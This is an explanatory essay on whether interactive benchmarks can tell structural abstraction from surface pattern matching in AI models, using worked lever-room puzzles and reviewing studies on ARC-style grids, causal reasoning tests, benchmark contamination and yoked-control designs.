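# Interactive benchmarks for structural generalisation: can they tell abstraction from pattern matching?

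## What is structural generalisation, and what would count as evidence of it?

Structural generalisation is the ability to learn how the parts of one situation depend on each other and to use that knowledge in another situation, where the parts look different. Psychologists have long studied it in people, mostly under the name of analogy. AI researchers now test for it in models, and some of the newer tests are interactive benchmarks, in which the system acts in an unfamiliar environment, sees what its actions do and uses the results to choose its next action, without being told the rules. In a static benchmark, all the evidence is fixed in advance and the system only answers. Some designers of interactive benchmarks make the strong claim that these tests can separate abstraction from an easier kind of success that depends on familiar appearances. We can define most of the terms in that claim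 with a puzzle small enough to solve on paper.

### The three-lever room

A red, a blue and a green lever stand in a row, from left to right, under a light. On each try, the solver pushes two different levers, one after the other, and then both spring back. The red lever unlocks the other two, so the light turns on only if the solver pushes red first and then blue or green. This is a hidden rule, meaning a rule of the environment that the solver isn't told and has to infer. The task is to find the two orders that work, out of six possible.

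In a second room the levers hang on a different wall. Green is now on the left, red in the middle and blue on the right, and this time the blue lever unlocks the other two. Colour and position are surface features, because changing them would not change how the room works. Both rooms have the same structure, in which one lever unlocks two others and either of those turns on the light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines causal structure in much the same way, as the system of direct causal relations among a chosen set of variables. If we draw these relations as arrows, the diagrams for the two rooms differ only in the levers' names.

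A structure is a common cause when one part enables several others, and a common effect when the arrows are reversed, as when red and green each unlock blue, and blue turns on the light. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives household examples of both. A failing power strip cuts off the lamp, the laptop and the television together (common cause), while a phone unlocks with a fingerprint, a face or a passcode (common effect). In the lever room, the two structures are more alike than those examples suggest, because a successful try in either one uses the special lever and one of the others. The tries differ only in order, with the special lever first under a common cause and last under a common effect, so a list of the levers used in each successful try would not distinguish the structures.

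Pushing a lever yourself is an intervention, which in the encyclopedia's terms means setting a variable's value by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the rest of the system alone. A visitor who only watches a caretaker push the red lever and then the blue one every evening learns that this order works. The visitor can't learn whether green would work as well as blue, or whether red matters at all, until someone tries it.

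### Two hypotheses about the same success

Suppose a system finds both working orders in the first room. It may have abstracted the structure ("one lever unlocks the other two"), representing it in a form it can use where the surface features differ. Or it may have learnt "red first", which is context-bound pattern matching because its success depends on surface features, or on resemblance to cases the system has already seen, and it fails when these change. The system's behaviour in the first room may not show which it has learnt, because either is enough for full marks there.

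The two hypotheses predict different results in the second room. Transfer is a change in performance on a new task due to experience with an earlier one, and it is positive if the experience helps and negative if it hurts. The abstraction hypothesis predicts positive transfer, so the system should learn the second room faster than it would have without the first. The pattern-matching hypothesis predicts that the system will have to start again, or will do even worse if it keeps relying on the old colours. The puzzle is small enough that we can calculate how large the differences should be.

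| What the solver brings to the second room | Average tries to the first working order | Average tries to find both |
|---|---|---|
| The structure: one lever unlocks the other two | 2 | 3 |
| Nothing: runs through the six orders at random, without repeats | 2⅓ | 4⅔ |
| A colour habit: red first, then whatever is left | 3⅔ | 5⅓ |

A solver who knows the structure can rule out a lever after one failed try that begins with it. Its first success is therefore equally likely to come on try one, two or three, and its second comes on the next try. A solver with no prior knowledge searches six orders at random, two of which work, and finds them on average at tries 7/3 and 14/3. A solver with the colour habit wastes two tries on red, then searches the four remaining orders.

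The gaps in the table are small compared with the luck in any one room. A solver who doesn't know the structure still finds both orders within three tries one time in five, so one quick success is very weak evidence, and a test needs many rooms or many solvers. Xiang and colleagues put a lot of weight on when the gain appears. They read help from the very first attempt as the mark of a portable structure, and help that arrives only after a first solution as a sign that the system had to map out the new room before it could use its old knowledge. But in the three-lever room, the structure saves only a third of a try before the first success and four thirds of a try after it, so even a perfect abstracter would show most of its gain late. How much an early gain can reveal depends on how far the structure narrows the search before the first success, which varies from puzzle to puzzle.

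Faster learning can also have less interesting causes. The system may just have got used to the format. If so, it would also learn faster in a second room with a common-effect rule, which is worth testing. Or it may already have known about master switches and learnt nothing from the first room.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses text games whose rules run against common sense, partly to rule out that last possibility. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. The results include something close to an example of each of the two hypotheses. In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change from one episode to the next while the underlying rule stays the same. For comparison, the same systems also play versions where nothing changes. Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, improved by 4.90 points of normalised score per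 episode when nothing changed and by 2.23 when the surface did. The stronger Claude Opus 5 improved by 4.10 and 3.51 points respectively. In one run of a game with a series of bosses, Opus 5 applied a rule it had learnt from earlier bosses to new ones, whereas Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences again.

Sonnet 5 improved faster than Opus 5 in the comparison games, where nothing moved. Without those games, it might have looked like a slow learner. When the games changed, it still improved at nearly half that rate. A system that started from scratch in every episode would hardly improve at all, so Sonnet 5 carried something over. The two hypotheses are better treated as the ends of a range, and a learner can fit both at once. Edmonds and Qi's *Decomposing Human Causal Learning* models human learning as a bottom-up process that links the attributes of objects to effects, together with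 a top-down process that encodes the causal structure.

### How much has to change?

The second room is an easy case because only the labels moved. A room with a fourth lever, where one lever unlocks the other three, also changes the number of levers. In *Human Causal Transfer*, Edmonds, Kubricht and colleagues (2018) gave people a similar problem in OpenLock, a virtual escape room in which levers open a door. Some participants practised on simpler rooms before they tried rooms with four active levers.

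A test can also combine familiar structures in a new way. For example, the light of a common-cause room might serve as one of the enabling levers in a common-effect room, so the solver may know both structures but never have seen them joined. Or the room may contain a new kind of rule, such as a lever that responds only to every second push. Then there is no old structure to carry over, and any gain from practice must come from something more general, such as the habit of changing one thing at a time. *Witness* (2026), a study of whether training language models on games with hidden rules helps them elsewhere, scores new combinations and new rule elements separately. That seems right, because a system could manage one and fail at the other, and an average would hide the difference. It also means that a claim that a model generalises is incomplete unless it states what changed between practice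 and test.

### Structure mapping and problem schemas

The standard distinction between surface and structure comes from Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983). She described a situation as a set of objects with attributes, which concern one object, as in RED(lever 1), and relations, which concern two or more, as in UNLOCKS(lever 1, lever 2). In her account, a person understands an analogy by pairing the objects of the familiar case with those of the new one, discarding the attributes and trying to keep the relations. Her main example compares the hydrogen atom with the solar system. The electron goes round the nucleus as a planet goes round the sun, but the sun's yellow colour is an attribute, so it isn't carried over to the nucleus.

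People don't carry over every relation either. They map "more massive than" from the sun and planet to the nucleus and electron, but not "hotter than". Gentner's explanation is that people prefer to map whole systems of connected relations, and that mass belongs to a system with attraction and orbit while heat stands outside it. She called this the systematicity principle. The lever room example needs this principle because a rule of "keep the relations" would also keep LEFT-OF(lever 1, lever 2). That relation should be dropped because nothing else in the room depends on it.

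Gentner also distinguished analogy from abstraction, using "abstraction" in a narrower sense than the one used so far. In an analogy, the solver starts from a concrete case and drops details such as colour, whereas an abstraction starts from something already generic, as in "the atom is a central force system". She treated the difference as one of degree. A solver could therefore handle the second lever room by remembering the first and translating, or by applying the generic rule "one unlocks two", and might need the same number of tries either way.

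In *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, Gick and Holyoak (1983) studied how people arrive at the generic version. Participants had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays, when rays strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once. Beforehand, participants read stories that used the same solution in a different setting, such as one about a general who takes a fortress by sending small groups of men down several roads. One story seldom gave people the general pattern, or problem schema, even when it came with a diagram or a statement of the principle. Two stories often did, once people had to describe what the two had in common, and the quality of the schema in those descriptions predicted who would solve the tumour problem. This suggests that testing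 transfer from a single practice room is risky, because a solver who has seen only one room can't know that redness was irrelevant.

Their earlier study, *Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980), had found a further difficulty: people tended to produce the matching solution provided they got a hint to use the story. *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer* (Catrambone and Holyoak, 1989) measured the effect of that hint. Among students who read two stories, 47% of those who had compared them solved the tumour problem unprompted, against 16% of those who had not, though the groups were small (19 students each). When the experimenters put an unrelated half-hour questionnaire between the stories and the problem, unprompted success fell to 11% and 10%, about what people manage with no story. After a hint, total success rose to 71% and 58%.

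So most of these students had what they needed but did not think to use it. The entry on analogy in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides transfer into retrieving the old case, mapping it onto the new one and evaluating the result, and reports that retrieval mostly follows surface similarity. A system that starts again in the second lever room may have abstracted the structure of the first but failed to retrieve it. In people at least, failing to transfer a structure is poor evidence of not having abstracted it, and it would be odd to hold models to a stricter standard without saying so.

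### What a score leaves open

Researchers have also measured the opposite error, success without the intended structure. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested several reasoning models from 2025 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after some change, works out the change and applies it to a new grid. The researchers also asked for the rule in words. OpenAI's o3, working from text with programming tools, got 75.6% of the grids right, against 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead took the rarest colour codes, sorted them by number and picked the second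 smallest, which happened to be the right colour.

Those percentages allow only a rough comparison with people, because people saw pictures where the model saw numbers, and the researchers could not classify roughly 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids. A written rule may also fit an answer without being the rule that produced it. Still, the gap reversed when the models got pictures, with o3 stating the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but producing the right grid for only 29.2%. Grid accuracy alone can therefore overstate a system's grasp of the rules in one format and understate it in another.

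A solver could describe both rooms in the lever example perfectly and still not notice that they work the same way. *GEB-Bench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presented patterns such as recursion as pictures, stories and mathematical statements. It asked models both to name the pattern and to match items that shared one. Models sometimes named the pattern correctly in the picture and in every candidate story, but still chose the wrong story.

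A system may also abstract something other than what the designer intended. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 new grid puzzles around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", and examined the internal representations of models that attempted them. The representations clustered much more by what happens to the objects (recolouring, removal, movement) than by the designers' concepts. The models had therefore captured real structure across puzzles with different rules, but it differed from the structure the designers had used to group them. The models were also unreliable. The best one averaged 63% across concepts, and every model got all ten test grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

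Xiang and colleagues claim that OpenLock can distinguish abstraction from pattern matching tied to one context, and that no static benchmark can. *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of discovery games, makes a narrower claim: tests with fixed examples isolate rule abstraction cleanly but cannot measure how well a system chooses what to try next. The two claims are separate because a test can change a problem's surface without requiring the solver to act. For example, a written test could give the results of all six tries in the first lever room and two from the second, then ask which order to try next. Can a test that requires acting and transfer separate the two hypotheses about the solver of the first room where a question-and-answer test cannot?

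## Why can a question-and-answer test fail to tell abstraction from pattern matching?

If an examiner asks which lever to push first in the first lever room, a solver with the structure and a solver with the colour habit both say red. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how general the problem is:

*odds of abstraction after the test = odds before × (chance of this score under abstraction ÷ chance of this score under pattern matching)*

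If both hypotheses make a perfect score certain, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however many such questions the test includes. But a written question about the second room, with a few results from it, would separate the two solvers, because the one with the colour habit would still answer red. So whether a question-and-answer test can distinguish the hypotheses depends on which questions it includes.

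How much a test reveals also depends on who is answering. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why an exam can be good evidence about people but poor evidence about models. It treats any understanding of a concept, right or wrong, as a function that sorts examples into valid and invalid. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions can catch everyone who has misunderstood. The paper calls a minimal set of such questions a keystone, and shows that a keystone also works for models if they can misunderstand the concept in exactly the ways that people can. It would even be enough if every misunderstanding a model could have led to at least one wrong answer on the keystone. But nobody has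 a list of the ways a model can misunderstand a concept, so in practice researchers have to look for counterexamples.

Mancoridis and colleagues looked for concepts that a model could define but not use, testing seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example and 40% of the time when asked to edit one. The published failure rate for judging examples is 55%, but that scale counts pure guessing as 100%, so the models got about 27 or 28 answers in 100 wrong. GPT-4o, for example, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognised that they didn't rhyme. The argument assumes that people who can define a concept can also use it. That seems too strong for some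 of these tasks, since plenty of people can explain iambic pentameter but can't write it.

### When training has covered the test

Test designers usually guard against memorised answers by keeping the test private. The designers of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two sets of coloured-grid puzzles in the format that ConceptARC borrowed, did this and also made each puzzle different from the others. ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces an interactive successor to both, describes how training can get round these precautions. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles of the same type, solve them and check the answers automatically, then trains it on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. Few of the private puzzles are then very different from puzzles the model has practised on, even though none has leaked.

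The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this has happened to both tests, whether or not anyone intended it. The Foundation gave the models grids of digits without mentioning ARC-AGI or explaining which colour each digit stands for. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think still called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, which is the ARC convention. This is good evidence that the model's training data included the format, but it doesn't show how much that affected the model's score.

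Beger and colleagues came closer to measuring that. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as & and @, which kept the structure of every puzzle the same, and gave both versions to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Averaged over two runs, its score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The scores should have stayed the same if GPT-5.2 worked from structure alone, and collapsed if it depended entirely on the digits, but the results fell between the two. The experiment was preliminary and tested only one model, and rows of punctuation may be harder for a language model to read for reasons unrelated to ARC. Shuffling the digits among themselves would have been a cleaner test.

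Testing models on new puzzles is another way to look for the effect of training. Mondorf and colleagues gave eight models the original ConceptARC puzzles, public since 2023, and their own new ones. Average accuracy was 54% on the old set and 31% on the new. Memory may explain some of that gap, but the new puzzles may also be harder. For example, the new counting puzzles usually require drawing the count as coloured stripes over the original grid, whereas the old ones typically required a separate bar. The models ranked in much the same order on both sets, so if training inflated the old scores, it did so fairly evenly across models.

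### When the wording gives the answer away

Questions about cause and effect have a further weakness, because ordinary text is full of correct causal claims. A model that has often read that smoking causes cancer can answer a question about smoking and cancer by repeating the claim. Zečević and colleagues raised this "causal parrot" objection in 2023, arguing that language models may answer causal questions from memorised correlations without reasoning over a causal model. *Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) describes memorisation and causal reasoning as "observationally indistinguishable" on an ordinary benchmark question, because the question contains both the causal structure and the familiar words.

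Yu and Zhou separated abstraction from pattern matching by replacing the names of variables with placeholders (smoking becomes X1, cancer becomes X2) and leaving the rest of each question unchanged. They tested fourteen models on three benchmarks. The most suitable is CLadder, whose yes-or-no questions state the relevant probabilities, so a solver who works from the numbers should give the same answer with or without the names. On CLadder's questions about interventions, the average score fell from 61.8% to 54.2% for five smaller models and from 64.2% to 57.5% for nine larger ones.

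Because guessing already gets 50%, these drops are larger than they look. The smaller models lost about two thirds of their advantage over guessing, and the larger ones lost about half. The loss also varied with the topic, roughly as we would expect if the parrot objection were right. Among the smaller models, accuracy fell by 21 points on questions about vaccines and 12 on questions about smoking, topics on which text contains many strong causal claims. It rose by 9 points on questions about water.

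Yu and Zhou's two controls are less convincing. Placeholders didn't lower accuracy on questions about plain correlation, which they take to show that placeholders don't make questions harder in general. Nor did they lower accuracy on CLadder's nonsense-word questions, which had no familiar vocabulary to remove. But these two comparisons included only the smaller models, which were close to chance on both kinds of question to begin with, so their accuracy had almost no room to fall.

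The drops on the other two benchmarks were much larger. The nine larger models fell from 91.6% to 62.0% on CRASS, which asks what would have happened if something had been different, and from 81.1% to 63.0% on e-CARE, which covers everyday causes and effects. These drops are weaker evidence, though. Neither benchmark lists its variables, so Yu and Zhou replaced every noun, which can remove information needed for the answer. For example, if a question asks what would have happened if a dropped vase had been a cushion, nobody can answer it without those two nouns, however well they reason about causes.

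The set-up also required the models to answer at once, without working anything out. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, lost only 3.2 points on CLadder and 15 to 16 on the other two, although about a fifth of its outputs contained no usable answer. The replacement procedure also made at least one mistake. In an example that Yu and Zhou print, freckles become X3, but the reworded question asks about X2, which stands for the "treatment" in "drug treatment". Caliper provides good evidence that familiar names accounted for much of these models' accuracy on CLadder when they answered immediately, but it is much less informative about a model that takes the time to do the calculation.

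### When a simpler rule also fits

Even with fresh puzzles and neutral names, a handful of examples always fits more than one rule. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by colour code, and removing the first two. This rule fit every example but gave the wrong grid on the test, so in this case the test distinguished it from the intended rule. We can see how often that happens by converting the percentages that Beger and colleagues published for o3, working from text with programming tools, back into numbers of grids.

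| Rule that o3 stated | Right grids | Wrong grids | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intended rule | 264 | 11 | 96% |
| An unintended rule that fits the examples | 76 | 61 | 55% |
| A rule that does not fit the examples | 23 | 42 | 35% |

Based on the first two shares, a right grid is about 1.7 times as likely under the intended rule as under an unintended one that fits the examples. Among rules that fit, the odds that o3 had the intended one were 2 to 1 before anyone looked at its grid. By Bayes' rule, a right grid raised them only to 3.5 to 1. This assumes that o3 used the rule it stated, which seems a fair approximation, since the grid followed from the stated rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

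Testing each rule on more grids gives weaker evidence than the number of grids suggests, because an unintended rule doesn't have an independent chance of failing on each one. A rule about colour codes can keep giving right answers for as long as the new grids use the codes in the same way as the old ones. If the chances were independent, ten right answers in a row would favour the intended rule by more than 200 to 1, but the true figure must be lower.

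This is why Mondorf and colleagues used ten test grids per puzzle. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one grid right on 93% of the puzzles but all ten right on only 23%. On 70% of the puzzles, it got some grids right and others wrong, so a test with one grid per puzzle would have marked it right or wrong depending on which grid it used.

More examples can also help. The same researchers trained a small network from scratch on only their puzzles. With three examples of each puzzle, it got all ten test grids right on 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so on 58%, far more than any of the large models solved with three. The network may have learned partial rules and shortcuts from three examples that the extra examples ruled out. But the extra examples also gave it eight times as much training data, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

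### When only the final answer counts

A solver with a usable rule should be able to do more with it than complete one grid. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested this with five models on 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Besides completing the usual grid, the models had to write the rule as a program, tell valid examples from corrupted ones, invent a new example, repair a broken one, and work back from an output to a possible input. The three proprietary models completed 84–89% of the grids. Each of the five models passed all five of the other tasks on between 21% and 58% of puzzles.

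The new tasks also changed the ranking that grid scores alone would give. Kimi K2.5 completed the fewest grids (63.4%), but it passed all five tasks on 38.6% of the puzzles. That was slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6 (37.6%), whose grid score was 24 percentage points higher.

Much of the overall drop comes from requiring five passes instead of one, though. A model with an independent 85% chance on each of five tasks passes all five only 44% of the time. A better comparison uses twenty puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every task. Running the five tasks once each exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while running a single task five times did so in 20.2%. So varying the task finds some failures that repetition misses, but most of the failures it finds look like ordinary unreliability.

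Another result in *PotARCin* is weaker evidence than it seems. When a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, the wrong answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. The researchers take this as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. But a wrong answer can agree with the program only where the program is also wrong, despite having passed its checks. Each task also ran in a fresh context, so the model had to infer the rule again every time and may have interpreted the same examples differently.

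On 50 new hand-made puzzles, the models passed all five tasks only 1–8% of the time. Training may explain some of the difference, since earlier reports say that Claude Opus 4.6 and a predecessor of GPT-5.4 had trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The new puzzles are probably harder too, as their designers place them between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty.

### How good can a static test get?

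The best defence of static tests is that none of these faults is essential to them. An examiner can rename the variables, add test grids and ask for several uses of a rule, and the questions will still have fixed evidence. Generating new items is already an old idea in this field. In 2024, GSM-Symbolic used templates to vary school mathematics problems and found that small variations could cause models to answer wrongly.

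Two newer projects apply the idea to causal reasoning. In *CausalARC*, each grid puzzle comes from a fully specified causal model. The examples can therefore show what happens without interference, what happens after an intervention, and what would have happened in the same case if something had been different. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* also controls the training. The researchers invented a causal world, described it in text, trained existing models further on that text and tested them. Because the researchers wrote everything the models had read about this world, they could tell a remembered fact from an inference. The test was entirely static, but it gave evidence about abstraction. The models learnt individual mechanisms but struggled to combine them into new chains or apply them to scenarios with a different structure.

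The most thorough static design is *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026), where the answer has to be a working rule. For example, suppose that red, blue and green switches control a light. The light is on when red and blue are on and green is off. It is off when only blue or only red is on. "Red and blue" fits all three observations, but so does "red and at least one of the others". The two rules disagree only about a case we haven't seen, with red and green on and blue off. An examiner who knows the true rule can hold that case back and use it as the test.

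In ReplaySCM, each item contains several tables that record what a small system of on-off variables did under different interventions. The solver writes a logical formula for each variable that depends on others. A program then runs the formulas, first under the interventions in the tables and then under new ones. Formulas that behave correctly get full marks however the solver wrote them. The variables have names like X1 and X2 that carry no hints, and the item generator adds evidence to rule out simple shortcut formulas that would otherwise fit the tables. The easier version shows the solver the order in which the variables can depend on each other, while the harder version hides it.

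| Solver | Order given: fits all tables | Order given: also right on all new interventions | Order hidden: fits all tables | Order hidden: also right on all new interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 34% | 63% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 29% | 42% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 26% | 18% | 12% |
| Conventional search program | 98% | 60% | 90% | 54% |

The search program shows that the tables nearly always allow a solution. Its advantage was that it could try a great many formulas, while the models had one attempt and no tools. A model allowed to run code might have written a similar search. When Batzoglou also hid which variables were inputs, GPT-5.4 fitted all the tables in 8% of the items and passed the new interventions in 2%, compared with 95% and 56% for the search program.

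Even the search program often found a rule that explained everything it had seen but failed on something new. Of the rules that fitted all the tables in the easier version, only 61% of the program's and 56% of GPT-5.4's passed every new intervention. Some of these failures happened because the evidence left more than one rule open, as in the example of the light. For 100 of the underlying systems, Batzoglou therefore added tables until they ruled out every rival rule he had found. After that, every language model answer that fitted the tables also passed all the new interventions. This shows that an examiner who chooses the evidence carefully can remove most of the ambiguity without letting the solver act, though it doesn't prove that only one rule was left, because his searches for rivals were limited.

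ReplaySCM doesn't test abstraction in the full sense, because the new interventions apply to the same system with the same variable names. A solver could pass with a rule about X1 and X2 yet be unable to recognise the same structure in another system. An examiner could test for that on paper, but would need a second system with the same structure and different names, and a third with a different structure for comparison.

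### Which limits remain?

Familiar puzzles, revealing words, thin evidence and narrow marking are therefore faults of badly built static tests. A static test can tell abstraction from pattern matching whenever the two would lead to different answers to its questions, so Xiang and colleagues' claim about static benchmarks is too strong.

A static test can't let the system choose its own evidence, but it can test a related skill. In another part of ReplaySCM, the model received a rule that fitted the tables and had to produce a different one that also fitted them, along with an intervention for which the two rules would give different results. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 96% of these items when it was given the order of the variables and in 84% when it wasn't. So a written test can check whether a model can design a useful experiment when asked, but not whether it would run one unprompted or what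 it would do after a surprising result. Batzoglou names interactive versions, in which models propose interventions and revise their rules, as a next step.

Static tests also usually don't show how learning progresses. The two hypotheses about the lever rooms made predictions about the number of tries, which can't be measured from a single final answer. Researchers can vary the amount of evidence, as Mondorf and colleagues did with three examples and then 24, but the solver starts afresh each time. This limit is less strict than the first, because an examiner could reveal a fixed series of results one at a time and ask for a prediction after each. That would show the solver learning even though it never acted. But the next result would be the same whatever the solver predicted, so the test still couldn't show how well the solver directs its own learning.

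## What does letting the system act add, in principle?

Acting lets the system intervene to separate causes from correlations and choose evidence that targets its current uncertainties. It also produces a learning curve that evaluators can compare across rooms.

### Setting a dial instead of reading it

Suppose a room's light is on half the time, and a dial on the wall usually reads "high" when the light is on and "low" when it is off. In one version of the room, the dial controls the light, which follows it 82% of the time. In another, a hidden timer drives both, and the dial and the light each follow the timer 90% of the time, independently. The dial and the light therefore also agree 82% of the time in this version (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A visitor who only watches will see the same pattern in both rooms, however long the visit lasts.

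A visitor who keeps turning the dial to high by hand will see the light come on 82% of the time in the first room but only 50% of the time in the second, because a dial set by hand no longer carries any information about the timer. In the notation of causal modelling, P(light | high) is 0.82 in both rooms, while P(light | do(high)), the probability when someone sets the dial to high, is 0.82 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

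However, the solver doesn't have to intervene itself, because a static test can print the results of someone else's interventions, as ReplaySCM did. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that experimental data are still experimental when we read them in someone else's paper. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, make the much stronger claim that a program that never interacts could not generalise beyond its training. Their evidence is that language models do better with tools, which shows that interaction helps but not that it is necessary.

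### Choosing the next test

The case for acting is stronger when the solver has to decide what to try. Suppose the three levers now stay down when pushed, and the light depends only on which ones are down. It is on when either *any* or *all* of the levers in some group are down, and the solver doesn't know the group or which word applies. Three levers form seven non-empty groups, giving 14 combinations of group and word. But "any" and "all" mean the same thing for a group of one, so there are 11 distinct rules.

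In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave people and language models a similar machine with four objects. The paper's count of 32 hypotheses includes the empty group and counts every one-object rule twice. Removing the empty group and the duplicates leaves 26.

To test the three-lever room, the solver puts some levers down and looks at the light. Each test has two possible results, so three tests can distinguish at most eight rules and four tests at most 16. Distinguishing 11 rules therefore takes at least four tests in the worst case (log₂ 11 is about 3.46).

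The choice of tests matters as much as their number. Trying each lever alone identifies seven of the 11 rules. The other four are the "all" rules with two or more levers, and under every one of them the light stays off. Repeating the single-lever tests can't distinguish these four, so the solver would still have only a one-in-four chance of guessing the right one. Lampinen and colleagues point out in a footnote that where causes interact, the experimenter has to set them in combination.

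Four tests are always enough if the solver chooses each one after seeing the result of the last. It can start with red alone. If the light comes on, only four rules are left, and trying blue alone and then green alone settles which is right. If the light stays off, seven rules are left, and the solver can test blue and green together, which splits them four to three. It then needs at most two more tests to identify the rule.

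A list of tests fixed in advance must include each lever alone and each pair of levers, six tests in all. For example, only the test of red alone distinguishes "any of the three" from "blue or green", and only the test of red with blue distinguishes "both red and blue" from "all three".

Samiei and colleagues score each test by its information gain, log₂(*N* before ÷ *N* after), where *N* is the number of rules that still fit. The table shows the average gain from some possible tests in the three-lever room, assuming all the remaining rules are equally likely.

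| Situation | Test | Average gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Red alone | 0.95 |
| Start | All three levers | 0 |
| Red alone turned the light on | Blue alone | 1.00 |
| Red alone turned the light on | Blue and green | 0.81 |
| Red alone left the light off | Blue alone | 0.86 |
| Red alone left the light off | Blue and green | 0.99 |

Which second test is better depends on the first result, so we can use a log of the system's choices to check whether it took that result into account. But the differences between the tests are small, and a system that picks at random will often pick a good one, so, as in the first lever room, it takes many rooms to distinguish skill from luck.

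An examiner who already knows the rule can choose evidence better than any explorer can. If the rule is "red alone", two results are enough to identify it: red turns the light on, and blue and green together don't. No rule needs more than three results. A well-made static test may therefore give the solver better evidence than it could expect to collect itself.

### Separating the choice from the evidence

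A system that finds the rule may have chosen good tests, or it may have drawn good conclusions from mediocre ones. Researchers can separate these two explanations with a yoked control, in which a second system receives the complete record of the first one's tests and results, and both answer the same final question. Both have the same evidence, so a difference in their answers should come from the first system having chosen the tests.

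The design comes from animal research. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) recounts the classic experiment, in which pairs of dogs received the same electric shocks but only one dog in each pair could end them by pressing a panel. A day later, the dogs that had controlled the shocks learned to escape from a new box, but most of their partners didn't.

For a perfect reasoner, the difference in the lever room would be zero, because anyone who reads the four results can rule out the same ten rules. An advantage for the chooser therefore reflects the learner's limits. Someone who can keep only two or three rules in mind will learn more from tests aimed at those rules than from tests aimed at the rules somebody else has in mind. People seem to be limited in this way, since Samiei and colleagues found that they did better with tests they chose themselves.

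That study also had a third group, who proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests, to separate the effect of planning a test from that of seeing its result. I would be careful with this comparison, because people in this group also had to keep their own tests apart from the ones whose results they saw, and that alone could hurt their performance.

Yoking has an older problem, which Schulz credits to Church. The two members of a pair are different individuals, and events suit the one controlling them better than the other, so testing more pairs doesn't remove the bias. For example, in a puzzle where the solver decides when to stop, the record ends when the first solver is satisfied, whether or not the second one is. With language models, the two solvers can be copies of the same model. The copies may still behave differently by chance, but chance doesn't systematically favour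 either one.

Schulz describes work in which Ostrovski and colleagues yoked an AI system during training. They trained a passive agent on exactly the data from which an active agent of the same design had learned a task, and the passive agent failed. This result concerns how a network's weights change, so we can't infer from it how well a trained language model would do if it simply read the record of another model's tests.

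### Comparing one room with the next

In the any-or-all puzzle, we can calculate how much a solver should gain from knowing something about the rule in advance, if it always chooses the best tests.

| What the solver knows from earlier rooms | Rules left | Most tests needed | Average tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 | 4 | 3.5 |
| The light needs all of some group | 7 | 3 | 2.9 |
| The light needs both of some pair | 3 | 2 | 1.7 |

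Suppose the light needs a pair of levers in every room, but the pair and the colours change from room to room. A solver that picks up the pattern should drop from about 3.5 tests per room to 1.7, while one that treats each room as new should stay at 3.5, even if it gets every answer right.

Speed alone can mislead, however. Suppose either of two levers turns on the light in the next room, but the solver still expects to need both. It puts two levers down, the light comes on, and it gives a wrong answer after a single test. Any pair it tried would have led to a wrong answer, because every pair contains at least one lever that works and so turns on the light. Negative transfer would look like excellent progress on a graph of tests per room, so a benchmark has to report accuracy as well.

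Schulz's own experiment shows how a score at one moment can miss a difference in learning. It trained pairs of copies of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on a two-step button game. In each pair, one copy's rewards depended on its answers, while its twin received the same rewards whatever it answered. Both then trained on a new task with four possible targets. On two of these targets, the copies whose answers had affected their rewards started behind their twins but overtook them within four training updates, so a test at the start would have ranked the faster learners lower.

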